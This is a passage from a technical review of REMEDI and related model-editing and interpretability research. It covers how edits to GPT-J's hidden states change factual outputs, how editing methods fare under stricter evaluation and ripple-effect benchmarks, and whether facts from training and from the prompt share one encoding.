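To check whether the map had merely memorised its training attributes, Hernandez and colleagues split the test records by whether the attribute's text had appeared in training. Efficacy was 99.5% for the 3,311 records with familiar attributes and 95.5% for the 1,689 with unseen ones. Essence was slightly higher for the unseen attributes (26.5 against 23.9), which the researchers suggest is because the map had overfitted to the familiar ones.

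This is weak evidence for transfer to new attributes, because Hernandez and colleagues counted an attribute as familiar only if the text matched exactly. "Plays the sport of tennis" and "plays tennis professionally" would count as different attributes. CounterFact has only 749 objects in total, and its average of 645 records per relation implies about 34 relations. A training sample of 5,000 records probably covers nearly all the relations and many of the objects.

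The map can therefore handle new wordings and probably new combinations of familiar relations and objects. To test whether it transfers to a new kind of property, a researcher would have to remove every record about sport from the training data and then try to change Rapinoe's sport to tennis in the model.

### How the edit might work

Hernandez and colleagues trained maps at every layer of GPT-J and compared them on 1,000 records. Early layers worked best for CounterFact, so they chose layer 1. They had used layer 12 for the biographies, where the choice of layer mattered less. They suggest that an edit has to come early to override what the model learned in training.

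This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which early and middle MLPs add facts to the subject's state. An edit at layer 1 changes the input to those MLPs before they have added most of what the model associates with Rapinoe. Using causal tracing, Meng and colleagues found that early states act through later MLPs. Restoring a subject's early state lost its effect when they fixed that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values.

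An edit at layer 12 may also come too late, because Hochman and colleagues found that later words draw on a name's states in earlier layers as well. For an unknown person, those earlier states hold no old fact to pass on, which would explain why the layer mattered less for the biographies.

A second clue is the length of the edit vectors, which were many times longer than the states they changed on CounterFact but much shorter for the biographies. At least part of this contrast comes from the unedited states, whose average length was less than 100 on CounterFact and more than 1,500 in the biographies.

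Little of the original state may remain after the next layer rescales the edited state. For example, if the original state has length 1 and the edit adds a vector of length 3 at a right angle, the result has length √10, or about 3.16. Rescaling the result to length 1 shrinks the original part to a length of about 0.32.

These clues fit two accounts of what REMEDI does. One is that the edit encodes the new fact the way the model itself would, so that the state at "Rapinoe" resembles the state GPT-J would form for a tennis player. One result favours this account. After an edit placed Versace's headquarters in London, GPT-J continued with a list that included London's Savoy Hotel, although the edit's training rewarded only the target word.

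Alternatively, the edit might be an artificially strong signal that overpowers the later layers. The long vectors, the repeated "quarterback" and the anime series called Wiener schnitzel fit this account. So does the difference in efficacy between REMEDI (98.2) and the entities that really had the attribute (79.9), since the two scores should be similar if REMEDI reproduced the states of such entities. But GPT-J may not have learned the relevant fact about every swapped-in entity, and REMEDI could be encoding the attribute in the model's usual way, only more clearly than the model does.

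Several experiments could help decide between these accounts. Researchers could shorten the edit vector until the edited state had a normal length, and check whether the edit still worked. They could also test whether the edited state lies among the states of real tennis players. For a behavioural test, they could ask the model questions whose right answer is not the inserted word.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, ran tests of this last kind on nine weight-editing methods. These methods resemble REMEDI in that they first optimise a vector at the subject's last token so that the model outputs the new object. They then change the weights to produce that vector. One of them, MEMIT, extends ROME to many facts. On a version of CounterFact, it made Llama 3 8B output the inserted object for 98.2% of the edited prompts. When the researchers negated the prompts,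 as in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the model still output the inserted object 69.4% of the time.

The failure depended strongly on the data. The corresponding figure was only 6.2% on another set of counterfactual statements. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT succeeded on 93.4% of direct completions, but the model judged the resulting statements true only 37.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits probably rely on shortcuts from the subject to the inserted word. The same tests would be informative for REMEDI if researchers also ran the negated prompts on real tennis players, because an unedited model may make the same mistake about facts it learned in training.

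### Results under realistic evaluation

REMEDI's efficacy score does not require the model to write out an answer and stop. Many tests of weight edits have been lenient in other ways, and *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this leniency affects results. One common procedure, teacher forcing, supplies the correct earlier tokens while the model produces an answer. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" before it predicts the surname, even if it would have begun with another name. The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer.

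Yang and colleagues instead let the models generate freely and stop by themselves, and used another language model to judge the answers. Six editing methods then corrected an average of only 38.5% of Llama 2 7B's wrong answers, compared with about 96% under the usual procedure. ROME did better than that average. In Llama 3 8B, its success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.7% on CounterFact and from 98.7% to 69.1% on a new set of ordinary questions.

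Much of the loss came from text the models generated after the right answer. In one controlled comparison, ROME scored 95.4% when Yang and colleagues cut off the output at the length of the answer, but 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. After the answer, the edited model often generated repetitions or false statements. Some of REMEDI's outputs had the same faults, so its success rate would probably also fall under this evaluation.

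Yang and colleagues did not evaluate REMEDI, and they describe their study as limited to parameter-based methods. Of the methods they tested, GRACE is the most similar to REMEDI. It stores replacement values for certain activations and leaves the original weights unchanged. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but only 2.2% of its edits succeeded. Perfect specificity therefore means little without a demanding test of whether the edits work. ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% in the same experiment. REMEDI would avoid the damage to the weights that accumulates with ROME, but a user with 1,000 stored vectors would need a reliable way to choose among them.

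*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) both use free generation in their main evaluations. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a multiple-choice test in which an edited Llama 3 8B had to choose between the old and new answers. After editing with RLEdit, a weight-editing method, the model generated the new answer to 72.5% of questions but chose it only 41.9% of the time in the multiple-choice test, compared with 33.7% before editing. AlphaEdit, another weight-editing method, scored 78.0% on generation and 79.4% on multiple choice, so not every weight-editing method has this gap. Gu and colleagues did not test methods that store edits outside the model's weights.

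Cao and colleagues tested representation edits with prompts that cast doubt on the new fact. In Llama 2 7B, ROME scored 3% and 41% on two sets of such prompts, while SAKE scored 92% and 96%. SAKE may encode the new fact more robustly, or it may override the prompt because its map changes the state from which the model directly computes the next word.

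## Adding a property to a common noun, and whether its implications follow

After the edit that made Leonhard Euler an opera composer, GPT-J also generated a Venetian birthplace for him. In their third experiment, Hernandez and colleagues measured such side effects on common nouns, for which they had data on people's associations. For example, they added the property "is made of metal" to "olive" and checked whether GPT-J then assigned a higher probability to related properties, such as "is shiny".

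### Features that people list together

The data come from the McRae norms, a collection published in 2005 in which people listed features of everyday concepts. It covers 541 concepts and 2,526 features, and records how many people out of thirty named each feature for each concept. From these numbers, Hernandez and colleagues estimated how likely a thing with feature f₁ is to have feature f₂ as well:

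p(f₂ | f₁) = (1/N) Σ p(f₂ | c) p(f₁ | c)

The sum runs over all concepts c, and N is the number of concepts for which at least one person named f₁. The formula treats all concepts as equally common and assumes that naming one feature of a concept doesn't make a person more or less likely to name the other.

Suppose people named "is made of metal" for only two concepts. For spoons, 80% named it and 50% named "is shiny". For bells, the shares were 60% and 20%. The score is then (0.8·0.5 + 0.6·0.2)/2 = 0.26. A true conditional probability would divide by 0.8 + 0.6 instead of 2, giving 0.37, so the published formula tends to underestimate it. For a given added feature, this changes the scale of the scores but not the ranking of the other features.

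Hernandez and colleagues kept pairs of features with a score above 0.1 and sampled 5,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. For each pair, they picked a random concept that had neither feature. They measured how an edit changed the probability of three groups of features. Correlated features tend to occur with the added one, as "is shiny" does with "is made of metal". Original features are the ones people listed for the unedited concept, such as "is green" for an olive. Random features have no particular connection to the edit.

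### Results for the three groups

The table gives the average change in probability, in hundredths, with the standard deviation in brackets. It also gives the correlation (r) between GPT-J's probabilities and the human data. The human data are co-occurrence scores for correlated features, and the share of people who named the feature for original features.

| Features | Change, fact in prompt | Change, REMEDI | r, no edit | r, fact in prompt | r, REMEDI |
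|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.4 (0.7) | 7.1 (5.2) | .11 | .16 | .29 |
| Original | 0.0 (1.7) | 0.5 (3.6) | .26 | .25 | .19 |
| Random | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.9) | – | – | – |

REMEDI raised the probabilities of correlated features far more than a sentence in the prompt did. It barely changed those of random features, so it was not simply making every feature more likely. When Hernandez and colleagues added "is used for chopping wood" to seven concepts, the correlated features ended with high probabilities, and the original and random features with lower ones.

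A metal olive probably does become shinier in GPT-J's output, although the published figures are averages and do not include the olive. The evidence that it becomes inedible is weaker. Original features rose by 0.5 on average, but the spread was wide and some fell. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the ones that fell conflict with the added feature, as "edible" conflicts with "made of metal". But they did not score conflicting and compatible features separately, so the spread could also come from disturbance unrelated to meaning. The drop in correlation from .26 to .19 is equally ambiguous, because the human data are for ordinary olives, and a metal one ought to be different.

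The training also limits what the large rise in correlated features can show. In the two earlier experiments, the target word expressed the attribute itself. Here, Hernandez and colleagues computed the edit from one feature of a pair and trained the map to raise a word from the other. For the pair above, the map would receive "is made of metal" and learn to make "shiny" more likely after "olive". The test pairs were new, but they called for the same kind of change the map was trained to make, while the prompt had no comparable training. The result shows that an affine map can learn which features go together and apply that to new pairs, but not that GPT-J works out the consequences of an added property on its own.

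### Association and inference

An object used for chopping wood must have a hard edge. It will often have a wooden handle too, because axes do, but it doesn't need one. A model that relies on implication should treat these two features differently, whereas one that relies on association could raise the probability of both. The McRae data cannot distinguish implication from association, because the co-occurrence score is high for any features that people list together.

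The score also reflects direction poorly. Being made of metal is good evidence that a thing is hard, but being hard is weak evidence that it is metal. The sum in the formula is nevertheless the same in both directions, and only N differs. The score doesn't depend on the noun either. Nobody asked people what a metal olive would be like, so the rise in correlation from .11 to .29 means that GPT-J's probabilities moved closer to what people say about things that usually have the added feature. A correlation of .29 still accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The norms contain only what people thought to mention, so "inedible" may be missing from the description of a spoon.

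Work on weight edits suggests that side effects tend to fall on facts whose hidden states are similar to those of the edited fact. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of 11,427 facts at a single intermediate layer. Similarity between these states predicted which other facts an edit would disturb, with a rank correlation 62.2% higher on average than that of earlier measures. This similarity could connect a fact to its real implications, but also to facts that should stay the same.

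### RippleEdits

A test of inference needs questions whose answers follow from the edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built such a benchmark, RippleEdits, from 54 relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has several thousand edits, with about 19 to 27 test questions each. Suppose that an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then applies six criteria:

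- Logical generalization: Prince is now Nicholas's sibling.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's.
- Compositionality II: Nicholas is now a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- Subject aliasing: the new fact also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother is still the same person.

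Cohen and colleagues tested three weight-editing methods, MEND, ROME and MEMIT, on models from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model already knew the other facts involved. Average scores still ranged from 38 to 66%. The edited models handled aliases well, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. Logical generalization depended heavily on the entity. ROME's score on it in GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen entities but 5.5% for popular ones, which have more connected facts to update.

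A prompt that stated the new fact after "Imagine that" did better than ROME by 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. When ROME failed, the model gave the old answer in only about a fifth of the cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer.

Some consequences in RippleEdits are reasonable guesses rather than logical deductions. For example, Cohen and colleagues say that changing Lionel Messi's team should also change his country of residence, which a model could infer by association.

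### Questions with several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of facts in *MQuAKE*. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Each question in their counterfactual set has two to four steps and up to four edited facts. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact, and counted a question as correct if the model answered any of its three wordings correctly.

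Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-step questions correctly and often failed to combine facts even when it knew all of them. After MEMIT edits, it could recall 96.2% of the new facts individually but answered only 7.0% of the multi-step questions. It answered 7.4% after ROME edits and 8.0% after MEND edits.

Letting the model write out its intermediate steps raised ROME's score to 19.9%, compared with 39.5% for the unedited model. Zhong and colleagues did better with MeLLo, a system that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores the new facts as text, splits each question into smaller ones and checks each partial answer against the stored facts. With GPT-J, it scored 38.9% when it stored the edits for one question at a time and 14.2% when it stored those for 3,000 questions.

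### Methods that propagate an edit

One way to get an edit's implications right is to work them out beforehand and insert them as well. *ChainEdit* (2025) does this with logical rules. For example, when an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the system applies the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse. It queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets Mary, and adds the fact that Mary is Alice's mother. The inference happens outside the edited weights and depends on the rule being correct, which this one is not for anyone with a stepmother.

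*K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) takes the implied facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. After making Sunak prime minister, K-Edit adds a second edit that completes "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with "Akshata Murty". It applies both edits through MEMIT. This raised GPT-J's accuracy on MQuAKE from 8.1% to 14.5%. Accuracy was still 11.5% when Markowitz and colleagues removed the connections that the test questions needed, so about half of the gain came from something other than storing the tested answers. The total remained far below the 43.4% reported for the unedited model.

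Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, instead trained the editor to propagate facts. Their method uses a second network to transform the gradient of the new fact before applying it to the model's weights. During training, the edited model has to answer questions about the fact's consequences. The researchers split RippleEdits questions into those whose answer appears word for word in the new fact and those whose answer does not. Ordinary further training of a small Llama 3.2 model raised accuracy on the first group from 11.6% to 76.0% but lowered it on the second from 9.2% to 7.8%. On the second group, PropMEND scored 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the prompt, while the next best weight edit scored 12.7%.

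They then built a second dataset with well-known entities and tested how far the learned propagation transfers in a small Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy was 64.0% for entities and relations seen in training, 34.7% for new entities, 33.3% for new relations, and 17.7% when both were new. When both were new, the unedited model scored 9.1% without the fact in its prompt and 51.9% with it. With more training examples and a much larger editing network, accuracy rose to 98.5% for entities and relations seen in training but was still only 17.8% when both were new. An editor can evidently learn many particular consequences without learning to derive new ones, which may also explain REMEDI's result on the McRae norms.

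*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) compared training on multi-step questions with training on direct ones. Both gave similar recall of the new facts, but the multi-step questions made those facts much more usable. Accuracy on MQuAKE's consequences exceeded that of the best competing method by an average of 90%.

The problem persists for weight edits in larger models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. They then asked it for estimates that should depend on the fact, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining ovens. AlphaEdit mostly failed to change these estimates. A persuasive prompt changed them, as did training on thousands of invented documents consistent with the fact. The prompt's effect often disappeared when the researchers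 challenged the model, but the effect of training usually survived unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge.

### Whether a representation edit should do better

Cohen et al. and Zhong et al. both cite REMEDI but did not test it. None of the later studies above reports a score for it on these benchmarks. Its design still allows some predictions.

REMEDI can apply an edit about Prince only if the prompt contains his name. A question about the professions of Prince's siblings does, but questions about "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records" or about Nicholas's siblings do not, so GPT-J would give its old answers to them. Some weight edits have a related limitation. *CaKE* (2025) explains that a ROME edit takes effect only when the subject's representation passes through the edited layer. If the model has to identify Prince first, his representation may form only in a later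 layer. In *SUIT* (2025), all three weight-editing methods tested scored zero on compositionality II.

Editing the state at the end of the prompt avoids this, since it doesn't need the name. SAKE and MEGA both work this way and are the only representation edits here with published RippleEdits scores. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on popular entities. The 2025 figures come from Scialanga and colleagues, and the 2026 figures from Cao and colleagues.

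| Method | Compositionality I, 2025 | Compositionality II, 2025 | Compositionality I, 2026 | Compositionality II, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (weight edit) | 27.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 4 |
| SAKE | 44.3 | 27.6 | 13 | 24 |
| MEGA | – | – | 7 | 25 |

Both studies found an advantage on compositionality II, but the right answer there is the inserted object itself, so an edit that simply makes the model output "Nicholas Carminowe" can pass. Compositionality I requires a further fact about Nicholas. On that criterion, SAKE beat ROME in the first study but lost to it in the second, where it also inserted the original fact only 47% of the time. Scialanga and colleagues also helped SAKE by fitting its map to prompts that included implications written by another language model.

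*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model can use a fact added by a representation edit in a second reasoning step. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan, and a question asks for the head of state of her country of citizenship. Fine-tuned models answered only about 30% of such questions correctly, although they recalled the new fact almost every time. Many of their wrong answers repeated the inserted word, "Japan", instead of naming a person.

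Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of "the country she is a citizen of" with the state that the original model forms at "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55% on Qwen2.5 7B, and rose less on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The same replacement in a Qwen2.5 model with no weight edit gave 68%, compared with the 51% that the model scored on the same chains with its own facts. In a related test, the replacement worked in early and middle layers but failed in late ones.

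This puts the right state at the position from which the model retrieves the country. REMEDI would add its vector at "Lena Hart", and the later layers would have to turn that change into a usable representation of Japan. On CounterFact, REMEDI edits an early layer, which leaves enough later layers for this. But its training there rewards only outputting the new object, much as fine-tuning does, so it might fail in the same way. Researchers could settle the question by repeating Shi's measurement after a REMEDI edit. After fine-tuning, the state at the description of the country was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of the questions.

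## Whether facts from the prompt and facts from training share one encoding

Shi's replacement showed that a model can use a state formed in one sentence to answer a question in another. Hernandez and colleagues suggest more broadly that models represent and integrate knowledge from training and from the prompt "in a unified manner". For example, GPT-J may have learned in training that London Bridge is in London, or the prompt may state that the bridge is in Arizona. If they are right, the state at "London Bridge" should encode "is located in Arizona" along a similar direction whether the model learned this in training or read it one sentence earlier.

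The first evidence for a shared encoding is that REMEDI's maps, trained only on prompts without context, still produced occupation edits that helped GPT-J when the prompt included a biography. This shows that the later layers respond to the added vector in both settings. It doesn't show that reading a biography creates a similar vector at the person's name, so *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* also uses REMEDI's vectors to read unedited states.

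### REMEDI's vectors as a probe

The probe computes the usual edit vector, d = W h_attr + b, and takes its dot product with the entity's state instead of adding it. The dot product is larger the further the state points in the direction of d. Hernandez, Li and Andreas compute it for two competing attributes and predict that the model will favour the one with the larger dot product.

In the earlier invented example, Anita's state was (1, 2) and the vector for "is a lawyer" was (3, −0.5). Suppose the vector for "is a nurse" is (−0.5, 3). The score for "lawyer" is then 1·3 + 2·(−0.5) = 2, and the score for "nurse" is 1·(−0.5) + 2·3 = 5.5. If Anita is a lawyer, the probe predicts an error before the model has generated a word, because "nurse" has the higher score.

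Hernandez and colleagues tested this on CounterFact with the same map they had trained for editing. For facts from training, they compared the true attribute with the false one and predicted an error when the false one scored higher. For facts in the prompt, they gave GPT-J a false statement, such as that London Bridge is in Arizona, and then had it complete "To cross the London Bridge, one should travel to". "Arizona" counted as correct here, and ranking "London" higher was an error.

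The map was trained at layer 1, but the predictions were slightly more accurate when the entity's state came from later layers, as one would expect from Geva and colleagues' account of recall.

The table compares REMEDI with several alternatives. One skips the map and uses the attribute's state as the vector. The fact probe learns to predict true facts from the states, and the shortcut probe learns to predict the answers that GPT-J itself rates most likely. The supervised predictor learns from examples of GPT-J's errors and doesn't have to identify the wrong answer.

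| Method | Background facts, F1 | Background facts, phi | Facts in the prompt, F1 | Facts in the prompt, phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute state without a map | .34 | .17 | .34 | .08 |
| Fact probe | .33 | .21 | .38 | .18 |
| Shortcut probe | .53 | .43 | .40 | .21 |
| REMEDI | .39 | .26 | .42 | .24 |
| REMEDI on an untrained GPT-J | .54 | .09 | .51 | .04 |
| Supervised predictor | .94 | .93 | .94 | .93 |

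### Why an untrained network has a higher F1

By F1, REMEDI seems to work better on a GPT-J with random weights, which knows nothing about London Bridge, than on the real one. The two measures are

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

phi = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP is the number of errors the probe predicts, FP the number of false alarms, FN the number of errors it misses, and TN the number of correct answers for which it predicts no error. F1 leaves out TN, so it depends heavily on how common errors are.

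GPT-J ranked the false object above the true one in about 16% of the test records. An untrained network should do so about half the time, because it has not learned which object is true. Suppose a probe predicts these errors by flipping a coin for each of 1,000 prompts. If the network makes 160 errors, the probe catches 80, misses 80 and raises 420 false alarms, for an F1 of 160/660 = .24. If the network makes 500 errors, the probe catches 250, misses 250 and raises 250 false alarms, and F1 rises to .50. Phi is zero in both cases, because TP·TN equals FP·FN.

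This probably explains the untrained network's scores of .54 and .51. Phi is the fairer measure here because the two networks' error rates differ so much. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, recommend phi, which they call MCC, because it is high only if a classifier does well on all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), whereas F1 can be misleadingly high when one class is much larger than the other.

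F1 also overstates how well REMEDI does on the real GPT-J. A rule that predicted an error for every prompt would score about .28 on background facts and about .33 on facts in the prompt, where GPT-J was wrong about 20% of the time.

### How much the probe results support the claim

REMEDI's phi coefficient fell only slightly, from .26 on background facts to .24 on facts in the prompt, while the shortcut probe's fell from .43 to .21. This is Hernandez and colleagues' best evidence for a shared encoding, because they trained the map without any context. But REMEDI leads the shortcut probe by only .03 on facts in the prompt, and a phi of .24 is low. They acknowledge that the detection is not very accurate.

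The result may also have another explanation, which is that GPT-J ignores "Arizona" more often when it associates the bridge strongly with London. A strong association raises the score for "London", so the probe could predict the error even if the sentence about Arizona had no effect on the state at the name. Researchers could test this by applying the probe to the state from a prompt without that sentence. If phi stayed near .24, the probe would be detecting only background knowledge.

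The results for the other two models are weaker. For facts in the prompt, phi was .07 in Llama 2 13B and .01 in GPT-2 XL. A phi of .01 is no better than guessing, although Hernandez and colleagues describe the transfer to context as effective in all the models. In Llama 2, REMEDI did better than the other probes, whose phi values were zero or slightly negative. But its phi was only .19 on background facts, and it lost most of that predictive ability when the fact came from the prompt.

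In Llama 2, REMEDI's edits succeeded on 98% of CounterFact records, but the same kind of vector barely predicted whether the model would use a fact stated in the prompt. A vector can evidently change the output reliably without matching the representation the model forms at the entity's name when it reads the fact.

### Binding identifiers

Word order limits where the model can represent a fact stated in the prompt. In "Alice lives in the capital city of France", the state at "Alice" can't contain anything about France, which comes later. If the prompt then asks where Alice lives, the model could copy the information about France into the state at the second "Alice", as the unified account suggests. It could also leave the information at "France" and retrieve it when needed.

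With two people in the text, the model also has to keep track of which country belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this by adding a second sentence that places Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model marks the members of each pair with a shared label, a binding ID. In their account, the label is a vector added to the rest of the state:

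state at the name = f_E(name) + b_E(k)

state at the country = f_A(country) + b_A(k)

Here the label k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country whose label matches hers. The state at "Alice" doesn't need to contain "France", and the label would be the same if the first sentence were about Ryan and Scotland.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt tried to swap the labels without changing the names or countries. They subtracted the state at the first country from the state at the second and averaged the difference over 500 samples. The particular countries roughly cancel out, leaving an estimate of b_A(1) − b_A(0). They added this vector to the state at "France" and subtracted it from the state at "Thailand" in every layer of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. If the account is right, "France" should now carry Bob's label, and the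 model should place Bob in Paris and Alice in Bangkok.

They did the same with the names, and then with names and countries together, which should restore the original pairs. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original text. The scores correct for the model's general preference for some answers over others.

| Question about | No change | Labels swapped on countries | Labels swapped on names | Both swapped |
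|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | .99 | .00 | .00 | .97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | .03 | .01 | .99 |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at .97 or higher in every condition, so the effect depended on the vectors' direction. Making both swaps restored the right answers, which should not have happened if the vectors had simply damaged the states.

The labels also worked across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels from prompts with three people and three countries, then added label vectors estimated from prompts about coloured shapes. Accuracy rose to 71%, compared with 88% for labels from the original task, 31% for random vectors and 33% for chance. With labels estimated from biographies in *Bias in Bios*, which REMEDI had also used, accuracy reached only 47%. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore strongest for short, artificial sentences in which one word expresses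 the attribute.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in a multiple-choice task that put a letter before each option. A fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model stored each letter directly at the option's text. Replacing the states at the end of "Negative" with states from a prompt that gave the same word a different letter was almost enough to change the answer. They call this direct binding and compare it to REMEDI, which also combines an attribute with an entity in a single state. They conclude that models mainly use binding IDs and leave the relation between REMEDI and direct binding to later research.

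### Looking back for the answer

The label experiment shows that the model needs matching labels, but it doesn't show what the model carries forward from the first sentences to the answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this step in Llama 3 70B and two other models. They used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer to the question is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so the right answer is "tea", which is the first drink.

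The state at the final token of the second prompt was copied into the first, and the model then continued. When the state came from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the state contained the drink itself. When it came from a layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which neither prompt would normally produce. The copied state evidently meant something like "the drink mentioned first", and the model applied it to the story in the first prompt.

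Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The final token holds a pointer, and the word "beer" holds a matching address and the content to retrieve. Attention finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves its content. The labels for the character and the container start at their own tokens and move to the drink's token by about layers 33 to 38. Information about the entity therefore moves to the attribute's token, which is the reverse of the direction in REMEDI.

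Position alone is a poor predictor of a model's answers in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie". With 20 groups in the list, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The models also used the word in the question ("Ann") and a direct pointer to the answer word. A formula combining all three reached 95% agreement with Gemma 2 2B's answer probabilities, compared with 44% for position alone.

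One of their tests distinguishes a pointer from the answer especially clearly. They copied a final state from a prompt whose answer was "cod" into a prompt that never mentioned cod. When they copied the state from the last layer before retrieval, Gemma did not answer "cod", because what the pointer referred to was not in the new prompt. Gemma did answer "cod" when they copied the state from the next layer.

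Models can also update these links. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that a small set of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models passes on changed bindings and uses them when the prompt asks about the entity.

### What remains at the entity's name

These experiments show that models can retrieve a stated fact from where it appears in the text. They don't rule out that models also store a copy of the fact at later mentions of the entity's name, as the unified account requires.

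Two studies looked at the repeated name in a setting close to REMEDI's. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) applied causal tracing to more than 1,200 facts in Llama 2 and Phi-2, and found that the last token of the subject had a smaller effect on the answer when a relevant passage preceded the question. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, blocked attention between positions and found that the final token took information from the passage and little from the subject in the question. A model can thus use the same fact through different token positions, depending on whether the prompt states it.

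Probes at an entity's token find only a faint copy of the facts the prompt gives about that entity. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used texts that gave each of two entities its own colours. A probe at the first entity's token read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, by .07 in a Qwen model and .09 in a Pythia model. The advantage fell to about zero within 16 sentences of filler, though a persistent record should have lasted longer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) similarly found that Llama 3.1 70B does not consistently keep the current contents of several boxes in the state at the final token.

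Even when a probe can clearly read a copy of a fact, the model may not use that copy to answer questions about the fact. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3 32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." A probe could read Alice's trait from the tokens about Bob, but along a different direction than in Alice's own tokens. They then replaced the states in one sentence with states from a list that assigned the traits differently. Replacing Alice's sentence changed the model's answer to who was tall, but replacing Bob's did not. The model used the copy for other purposes, such as working out who came after Alice.

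Bogdan and Lindsey's result is a reason for caution about REMEDI's probe, which shows only that some information is readable. But they replaced all the tokens of a sentence at once, so their result doesn't distinguish the contribution of the name "Alice" from that of the word "tall".

### How an edit can work without a shared encoding

REMEDI and the lookback results are compatible if the model has more than one way to reach an answer. Attention extracts a fact learned in training from the subject's hidden state, but it can retrieve a fact stated in the prompt from the words that express it. REMEDI places its vector at the subject's name, where attention can extract the attribute as it would for a fact learned in training. The edit can then change the answer even when the model would normally have retrieved the stated fact from the words in the prompt.

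On this account, GPT-J's later layers respond to an attribute encoded in the representation of an entity's name, regardless of how it got there. REMEDI's results support this weaker sense of "unified" much better than the stronger claim that reading a sentence puts the attribute there.

The edit may even work through a pathway that the model rarely uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that changing part of an activation can activate a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but normally has little effect, and that an edit like ROME's can insert a fact this way even when the fact was not stored in the edited weights. This criticism applies less directly to REMEDI, because the same paper argues that this effect is less likely when the main hidden states are changed than when activations inside an MLP are changed.

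Training an intervention to have a large effect makes the problem more likely. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared copying a whole state between prompts with copying only a single direction, which they had trained to make the desired answer likely. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, copying the trained direction moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as copying the whole state, because the rest of the state shifted it the opposite way. When they trained the direction to match the network's own effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

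Trained directions had effects even at some places in the network where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Like the loss that produced these excess effects, REMEDI's target loss always rewards a higher probability for the target word. But REMEDI adds a vector instead of copying part of a state, so the comparison is only an analogy. The comparison still means that REMEDI's advantage over the prompt on CounterFact is not evidence that its vectors match the model's own encoding.

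### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would copy whole states, because this moves only what the model itself computed. Take two prompts that differ in one word: "London Bridge is located in Arizona. To cross London Bridge, one should travel to" and the same text with "Texas". Researchers would keep only cases in which the model uses the stated location, then make three changes to the Arizona prompt:

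- Replace the states at the second "London Bridge", in all layers, with those from the Texas prompt. If the answer becomes "Texas", the name carries the stated fact.
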